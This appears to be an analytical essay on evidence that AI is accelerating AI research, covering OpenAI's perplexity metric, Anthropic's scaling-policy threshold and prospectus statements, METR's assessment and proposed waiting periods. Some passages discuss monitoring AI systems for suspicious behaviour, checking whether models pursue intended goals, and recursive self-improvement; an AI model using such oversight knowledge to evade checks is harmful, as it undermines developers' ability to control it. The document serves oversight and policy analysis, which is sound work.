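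But pretraining is only part of what makes a model useful. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that the series shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's products improved enormously in that time, mainly through reasoning models and other training after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its perplexity score. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of the progress of those years.

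The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 225. If one divides the file into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other divides it into 225 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00, and it wrongly looks worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives both the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this correction for future comparisons. thezvi relays a concern that OpenAI's series may not account for a change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

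The results also depend on the choice of text. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own code. Pachocki says he chose this code because the company relies on it most, but grants that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. A model could also do better on this text by training on more code, without improving much elsewhere. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worried that the shape of the curve might result from how it was measured. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that there was little test data.

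Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. For OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.3, and almost half if it is 0.6. A steady improvement in the score could therefore mean steady or accelerating progress.

Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because the two companies' models use the same tokens. Other developers would need access to the same text or an agreed substitute. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. thezvi called on Anthropic to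 publish its own series, but thought the legal restrictions that follow a stock sale might prevent this until 14 December.

The curve falls steeply in 2026, beginning with GPT-5.3, the generation of the model that OpenAI had called "instrumental in creating itself". In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and "in a smaller part" to automation. He adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. His account is more informative than the February launch post and goes against OpenAI's interest in advertising its research agents, but OpenAI does not estimate how much automation contributed.

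Pachocki expects the balance to change. He thinks those discussing full automation overlook a nearer possibility, that AI could transform research on pretraining methods while people still run everything else. His evidence comes from mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model that scored about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. He thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers in that field have often missed simple ideas for years.

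The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Pachocki partly concedes, a pretraining idea needs experiments, whereas a mathematician can check a proof on paper. thezvi also questions whether the better prediction score caused the success in mathematics, since the models were improving in many other ways at the same time.

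## Safety reports and the share prospectus

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public in a safety report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. This statement affected which safeguards the company was supposed to have in place. In November the company told prospective shareholders in its share prospectus that it had met a safety threshold based on a doubling. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

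### The doubling threshold

Both statements refer to a capability threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. The newsletter lists a bot as co-author, but the article quotes the policy and the filings directly.

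Anthropic compares its pace of progress with two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. Suppose that without AI help its models would normally gain 12 points a year on some index, and once gained 16 a year during an unusually good stretch. A pace of 26 points a year is 2.2 times the first baseline but only 1.6 times the second. The difference matters because Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused its speed-up in 2025. If so, the 2025 pace arguably belongs in the baseline.

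The policy sets two further conditions. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its pace only by hiring people and buying processors would not qualify. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, which excludes a single lucky jump. The policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, doubling productivity would not be enough to double progress without more computing power.

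Benchmark scores can show a doubling only after it has happened, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Suppose research doubled in speed on 1 July, new methods took four months to reach a finished model, and three models released six weeks apart were enough to establish a new trend. The company would know in late January, almost seven months later. This delay is a good reason for the policy to count a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

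The policy links several plans to the threshold. Anthropic would record all critical AI development work, and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It would carry out ambitious security research and systematically assess whether its models pursue the goals it intends. It also wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own development closely, by the time it reaches the threshold.

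None of these plans is a pause. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Zvi on the thezvi blog, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. Reaching the threshold therefore creates an expectation that Anthropic will take certain steps, and critics can press it to take them but cannot force it to.

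### Three months of changing statements

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report, covering February to July | AI makes research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | Prospectus, original version | The company might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
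| 2 November | Prospectus, first amendment | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Prospectus, second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", as it had before. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic was less confident in this rating because models now scored close to the maximum on its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic was by then using its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. Anthropic had weaker evidence of what the models could not do, so its argument depended more on how fast they were improving.

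The later figures are consistent with the August report, since the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 is both "at least 1.5" and "less than 2". But part of the increase came from adding newer models that Anthropic had kept for internal use. As thezvi points out, the estimate rises above 1.7 when they are included. An outsider who tracked only released models would have seen a slower trend.

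In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. This was the most informative change in the prospectus, though it received less attention than the threshold. Zinner quotes nothing on when it happened or how large the acceleration was, which anyone who relied on Anthropic's earlier assurances about the pace would want to know.

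### How one model can miss a threshold that the company has met

The statements of 9 and 10 November have different subjects, although they look contradictory. Anthropic assessed one model in the system card and the whole company in the prospectus. It based its decision in the prospectus on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on "what we have observed from current models".

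Suppose Anthropic's models were improving at 1.8 times the baseline rate in early November, and the company forecast a rate of 2.3 times over the following year. Nobody could say that Mythos 5.2 had doubled the pace of progress, but the company would still meet the threshold because the policy counts an expected doubling. Unreleased models could widen the difference further, since they affect the company's pace but are not part of an assessment of Mythos 5.2.

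This explanation makes the two statements consistent, but it does not give outsiders a way to test the second one. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them and when. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, and the redacted material included forecasts for future models. After announcing its decision, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications.

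Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read her colleagues' assessment alongside the policy and also thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, thezvi reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat. The determination instead appeared five days later in an amended filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

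### The private version of the August report

METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research and had access to a longer, private version of the report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the public version understated the acceleration.

In the private version, Anthropic was less certain that the speed-up was below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator, a sign of acceleration that appears before finished models do, implied a factor of 1.97.

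At 1.97 times the baseline rate, two years of progress would take about 371 days, compared with 365 at twice the rate. On that indicator, "less than a factor of 2" was correct by less than a week. No available method can measure the pace of AI research that precisely, so Anthropic could not tell whether the true figure was above or below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

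In Anthropic's defence, the company had given a reason to think its estimate was too high, and a factor of two would not by itself have met the policy's other conditions. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The public version was probably right, but it expressed much less doubt than the private one. That doubt mattered because Anthropic wanted its safeguards ready by the time it crossed the threshold. If it crossed on 15 July, almost four months passed before it said so.

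METR could identify the problem only because Anthropic had shown it the private version. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from the review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on redacted information, but readers could not see that information.

### What a prospectus is worth as evidence

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the prospectus is the main part of it. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect, or omitted a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant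 to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable.

This makes a prospectus better evidence than a launch post. If Anthropic's records showed that Claude made 60% of contributions to the codebase, the claim of more than 90% would expose the company to expensive lawsuits. The law may also help explain the amendments. Investors have sued companies for presenting a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred, so Anthropic had a strong reason to replace a warning that it might miss an acceleration with an admission that it had missed one.

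But the law does not provide for anyone to measure the code or the research. SEC staff review the disclosures and ask questions, but they do not count lines of code or inspect experiments. Every prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has not vouched for its accuracy. Outside auditors examine the financial statements, but the 45-fold rise in code per engineer is an operating figure that Anthropic calculated itself. A vague claim, such as a share of undefined "contributions", is also harder to disprove than a precise one.

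The law is even weaker on opinions and forecasts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Anthropic's statement that it "made a determination" is one of fact, but its expectation that progress will double is a forecast. If progress slowed in 2027, a shareholder would have to show more than that the forecast was wrong.

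Anthropic told investors that its use of AI systems "has already been accelerating our research and development", but did not say by how much. In thezvi's reading of the original filing, "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The company also warned that it "may lose visibility" into some of its processes, and that people might find them difficult to understand and control. The prospectus is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe each Claude already helps to build the next, and that they are willing to accept legal liability for saying so, but it provides almost no evidence of how much each one helps.

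### Reasons to claim more, and reasons to claim less

If a company has told investors that its future depends on AI models building their successors, it benefits when investors believe it is succeeding. Sceptics made this point long before the prospectus appeared. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's call in June for the option of a pause came days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares, and quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Alarming claims can also draw regulators' attention to the leading developers while they continue to race.

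The blog Tech Trenches makes the case by listing warnings that Anthropic or its leaders issued close to the date of a product launch or financial event. For example, Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The blog does not claim to have proved that anyone planned the timing.

The dates are weak evidence that a warning was timed deliberately, because Anthropic's launches and financial events were so close together. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, filed its prospectus on 26 October, released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Every day from early September to early December was within three weeks of one of these events, so a warning issued on a random day in that period would also have seemed well timed.

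It is more useful to compare each statement with the company's interest at the time. In a safety report, Anthropic benefits from a low figure, because a factor below two keeps it under its threshold and means it doesn't have to justify its safeguards. METR found that the public version of the August report leaned in that direction. In a prospectus, a high figure may appeal to buyers, while a strongly worded warning protects the company if something goes wrong. Both interests favoured announcing on 10 November that Anthropic had met the threshold.

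Anthropic's plans were flexible, so it gave up little by declaring the threshold met nine days before the listing. The announcement would be more convincing if its policy had required it to stop training, because making it would then have been a serious sacrifice. The flexibility also gave Anthropic less reason to understate the pace in August, though it still had some, since a company that reaches its threshold has to answer awkward questions about whether its safeguards are ready.

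As a rough rule, these incentives make a developer's estimate of acceleration more likely to be too low in a safety report and too high in material for customers or investors. Anthropic's figures differed less than this might suggest. The company put the factor below two in the safety report and just below two in the private version, and announced an expected doubling in the prospectus. By November, the disagreement about how close the company was to the line had become small. The documents hardly address the separate question of how much of the speed-up came from AI.

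### Fourteen days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 by law

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive used these claims to argue for new rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he thought AI could not yet build its successor without people, but might be able to "in the near future".

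He proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days after they finish training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety work, and said it might lengthen the wait over time.

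Earlier delays at Anthropic mostly affected customers, whereas the new rule targets internal use. The company held Mythos back from general release for months in 2026, but its research staff were already using Mythos Preview in March, when 130 of them estimated their uplift. Withholding a model from the public does not slow the development of its successor if the people building that successor can use it.

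The effect depends on how much better the new model is than its predecessor, which staff can go on using during the wait. Suppose a research project would take 180 days with the old model. If the new model makes the work s times as fast and staff must wait w days to use it, the project takes

w + (180 − w)/s days.

| Speed with the new model, relative to the old | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
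|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 days | 125 days | 140 days | 150 days |
| 3 times | 60 days | 69 days | 100 days | 120 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

If a new model made research only modestly faster, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the project by less than a week. A 90-day wait would matter much more, especially if the model made research ten times as fast. Waiting periods also set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. If each model must do substantial work on the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Neither wait limits how much a model improves in each round.

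A waiting period also avoids the disagreement over 1.97 and 2. Because the rule depends on a date, a regulator would not need to estimate the pace of research or decide how much of it to credit to AI. But someone would have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier and when training ends. The rule would also need to cover early versions of a model, because a waiting period that starts when training ends would not restrict the kind of help that OpenAI described for GPT-5.3-Codex.

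Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and he acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were moving. So three weeks after Anthropic said it had met its threshold, it was still building up security work that it had planned to have done by then.

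### Whether anyone outside can check a pause

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

The prospectus provides some support here. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, to protect the model's weights from theft. The blog accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei's essay publicized it. It cannot confirm the length of the delay, because pretraining had not yet started.

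The 14-day rule is harder to verify, because Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches accepts the essay's suggestion that an evaluator could judge such cases, but finds no statement that anyone checks the 14 days or keeps a public log of the work done in them. The blog also cites Amodei's view that self-regulation by big technology firms is not "a complete solution". He was arguing for legislation, but the point applies equally to the voluntary rule.

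Legislation would create an outside authority, but not everyone thinks that would solve the problem. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had neglected the danger of giving officials so much power, and that rules for frontier developers would suit companies with large legal departments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, criticises Amodei's essay, arguing that even a perfectly enforced 90-day wait would be far too short. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, since America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

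Verification is at least technically possible. Brinsa reports that METR learned during its investigation when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. An evaluator who also knew when training had finished, and could see records of which model had worked on each research job, could check whether the company had waited 14 days. But those records would be commercially sensitive. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

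## METR's outside assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic to find out whether its models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. They published their conclusions on 5 November. Earlier estimates had come from the developers or from outsiders using what the developers chose to publish.

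METR's staff had not expected to find a large acceleration. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, they reasoned that improvements get harder to find over time and that progress depends on growth in computing power, so a clear speed-up would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input.

### What METR could see, and who paid

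Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. METR runs on donations and does not accept payment for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers give it access to their models and free use of them. This access probably creates more pressure than money would, because METR could not do this kind of work if developers stopped cooperating. METR still criticised Anthropic's August risk report.

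The data covered far more than benchmark scores. thezvi quotes METR's summary of it, from which the left column below is drawn.

| What Anthropic supplied | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for released and unreleased models | Are the models improving faster? |
| Computing power used in each type of training | Did faster growth in computing power cause it? |
| Headcount, and which staff made which advances | Did hiring cause it? |
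| Efficiency of algorithms and data over time | Did a research breakthrough or new data cause it? |
| Staff surveys, counts of code, spending on agents | How much do staff rely on AI? |
| Internal documents on autonomous research | Does Claude make advances alone? |
| Forecasts for a future model | Will the acceleration continue? |

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR and Anthropic had agreed on a broad range of subjects, excluding the most sensitive ones. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

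Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data, helped analyse it and commented on the work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help must have saved METR weeks, but it also meant METR relied on the company to tell it what data existed. An assessor with an employee's login could have searched for results that nobody had thought to mention.

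### Fitting two lines to the scores

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, one 20 points above scores 88%, and one 30 points above scores 95%. Equal gains in ability therefore produce smaller and smaller gains in the score, and the index corrects for this.

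hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal scores to Epoch's public ones, so the two indexes are not directly comparable. The set of tests also changes. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 behind earlier launches, and the values for older models shifted slightly, as abstatisticalconsulting, in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, noticed.

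To detect an acceleration, one plots the scores S against time t and fits two straight lines that meet at a break date τ:

S(t) = S₀ + r₁(t − τ) before the break,

S(t) = S₀ + r₂(t − τ) after it.

The acceleration is the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, r₂/r₁. METR estimated it at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with the break in October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the later slope at 29 points a year on a redrawn version of METR's graph, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. METR said Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

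The confidence interval reflects only the scatter of the scores around the lines, not uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks, models and method. METR therefore repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose podcast discussed the findings, almost every version gave a ratio of around two.

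None of these checks can show whether a point on the index means the same thing at the top of the scale as lower down. If points become easier to gain as models improve, steady progress will look like acceleration.

### Break dates and unreleased models

A ratio of slopes depends heavily on where the break falls and which models come after it. Suppose a developer's public models score 100, 106, 112, 121 and 130 at six-month intervals, and in month 24 it also has an unreleased model that scores 136. The simplest way to compare the two periods is to draw one line from the first model to the break and another from the break to the best model in month 24.

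| Break date | Ratio with public models only | Ratio with the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Month 12 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Month 18 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The same history is consistent with anything from a mild acceleration to more than a doubling. METR's fit uses many more models, so one extra data point changes it less, but adding the unreleased models still raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi.

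Trying many break dates and keeping the most striking one will also produce some apparent acceleration in noisy data, even if the underlying trend is steady. There is a reason to choose October 2025, since 80,000 Hours notes that Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours around then. But if METR picked the date because the graph bends there, 1.9 is probably a little too high.

The Indian Express reports that the new unreleased models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. They are at the far right of the graph, where a single point can change the line's slope most. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. They may be different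 saved states of the same models, in which case the public versions were barely behind. Model 4 scored much higher, and dprkay assumes it belongs to the Mythos family, Anthropic's largest models.

The graph could also reflect a one-off jump in ability when Mythos arrived. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings such a jump. After allowing for it, he found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. That would raise the earlier rate of 15 points a year to 21, so the jump would account for about 8 of the past year's 29 points. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the one before Mythos also fits the data quite well, though a jump alone does not.

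Ord's objection is a good one, because a company cannot repeat the same jump every year without paying for ever larger runs. Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. That may well be true, but critics can then dispute only the weaker part of METR's case, because the rest is not public.

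### Catching up with other developers

When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals or had tuned its models less closely to the tests than they had.

Catching up could produce such a gap. Suppose rivals led Anthropic by five points in October 2025, and the best model from any company had been gaining 17 points a year. If Anthropic's models then gained 29 points and took the lead, the best available score would have risen by only 24 points, or 1.4 times as fast as before. The 1.9 figure would then describe Anthropic's own progress accurately but overstate how much the frontier had sped up. Anthropic's rate might also fall once it is ahead, because catching up with others is easier than leading.

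If the rivals instead tuned their models to the benchmarks, their earlier scores exaggerated their lead. Anthropic's own history would then be the better guide, and the figure of 1.4 would be too low.

The argument predates METR's assessment. When Anthropic published its scores for Mythos Preview in April, Ramez Naam put them on Epoch's public scale and concluded that the model broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's, because Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Greenblatt doubted that this comparison meant much. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi thought it was meaningful but argued for comparing Mythos with earlier Claude models, which had scored lower on the scale than their general ability would suggest. In thezvi's view, if Mythos had overcome that deficit while sharing their weaknesses, the pace of progress had really changed.

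Public data give some support to both sides. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, and did not accelerate again when Anthropic's did. But 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who expected to cast doubt on METR's result, says he was convinced after using public data to check the comparison with other companies. Neither check can include models that developers have not released.

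### From a faster pace to its cause

METR's figures range from calculations that another statistician could repeat with the same data to opinions about evidence that few people have seen.

| Subject | METR's answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the AECI slope | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Measured |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measured |
| The same, with other developers' models | 1.4 times | Measured |
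| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | Judged, from AECI and redacted evidence |
| AI's share of the current acceleration | About 80% | Judged, mostly from redacted evidence |
| Bottlenecks in the next 12 months | No significant ones found | Judged, with low confidence |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute each year, but steady growth was already part of the old trend. Suppose that training compute triples every year and that each tripling adds 5 points to the index. Compute then contributes 5 points a year both before and after the break, so if total progress rises from 15 points a year to 29, the contribution from everything else must have risen from 10 points to 24. Compute could explain a steeper line only if it grew faster, and METR had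 the figures to check whether it did. This does not fully answer Ord, since a company can increase its total compute steadily and still put an unusually large share of it into one model.

METR says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This agrees with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI models had not helped them significantly. It conceded that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive.

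The timing supports the same conclusion. Help with research takes months to reach a finished model, so agents that became useful in October 2025 could hardly have caused an acceleration that began that month. A better coding model also raises benchmark scores directly, before anyone has used it to build anything. In April, thezvi noted that any effect of using Mythos would take another few months to appear. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by March, so its influence should show in the models that finished training between July and October. Most of the evidence for AI's contribution therefore depends on those models, which outsiders know least about.

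METR tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If models improve at twice the old rate, AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic would be improving them at 1.2 times the old rate without it. If AI's share were 50%, the rate without it would be 1.5 times the old one, and AI would be speeding up progress by only a third.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. In the public part, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, METR partly relies on ruling out other explanations. A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR does not think they can explain why it has lasted. Staff also told METR that AI had greatly sped up their areas. One said people find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR considers the interviews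 and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace, but gives little weight to the informal polls in which staff reported 12-fold gains.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist proposes an alternative explanation that an argument by elimination would have to rule out, and one that could last. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, which is visible even in the public index. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may have the same cause, with Anthropic getting there later.

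This is the best public challenge to METR's 80% estimate. It explains the size of the change, its date and the smaller figure that METR got when it included other developers. It does not refute METR, which saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and could have recognised such a cause. METR's estimate is also for October 2026, by which time AI could have been contributing more than whatever started the acceleration.

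Future scores could help decide between the two explanations. A new training method should produce one change of slope and then another straight line, which is how nostalgebraist reads the public data so far. If growing AI help is driving the progress, the line should keep getting steeper. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, but those signs are not public.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

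In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling would imply for researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to provide all of the acceleration, so they must improve more than twice as fast. Say that total progress used to be 1 unit a year and that compute provided a fraction f of it. After the doubling, algorithms must provide 2 − f instead of 1 − f, a rise by a factor of

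(2 − f) / (1 − f).

The result is 2.5 if compute provided a third of the old progress and 3 if it provided half, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5–3. She widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that the uplift needed at present is 10 times, meaning that each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day. A team of ten would achieve less, because its members have to coordinate.

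She notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the calculation assumes that AI caused nearly all of a real doubling, and each later step squares the previous step's uncertainty or adds to it. If the overall acceleration is 1.4 and compute provided a third of the old progress, the same first steps give a labour uplift of about 2.6, close to Kwa's estimate from the volume of code.

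### Assistance, autonomy and bottlenecks

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish similarly summarized the report's conclusion as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. However, researchers reported early signs of autonomous work in several parts of the training process, and METR expects it to play a larger role soon.

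METR thought Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. If METR is right about both the doubling and the lack of autonomy, Anthropic is now experiencing such an acceleration.

METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant limits in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. But METR is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. METR's list leaves out the one bottleneck that Anthropic had already named in public, the time people need to review what AI produces.

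Several commentators went further than METR. 80,000 Hours described how two years of progress could take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. thezvi thought that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR stated only that there is a significant risk of faster acceleration and that it may have missed important bottlenecks. The public data contain only one change of slope, which is not enough to show whether or when another will follow.

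METR also does not know how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work, because AECI consists mostly of tasks with answers that are easy to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between the two kinds of work is large. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends predict. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on those trends predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published anything as detailed.

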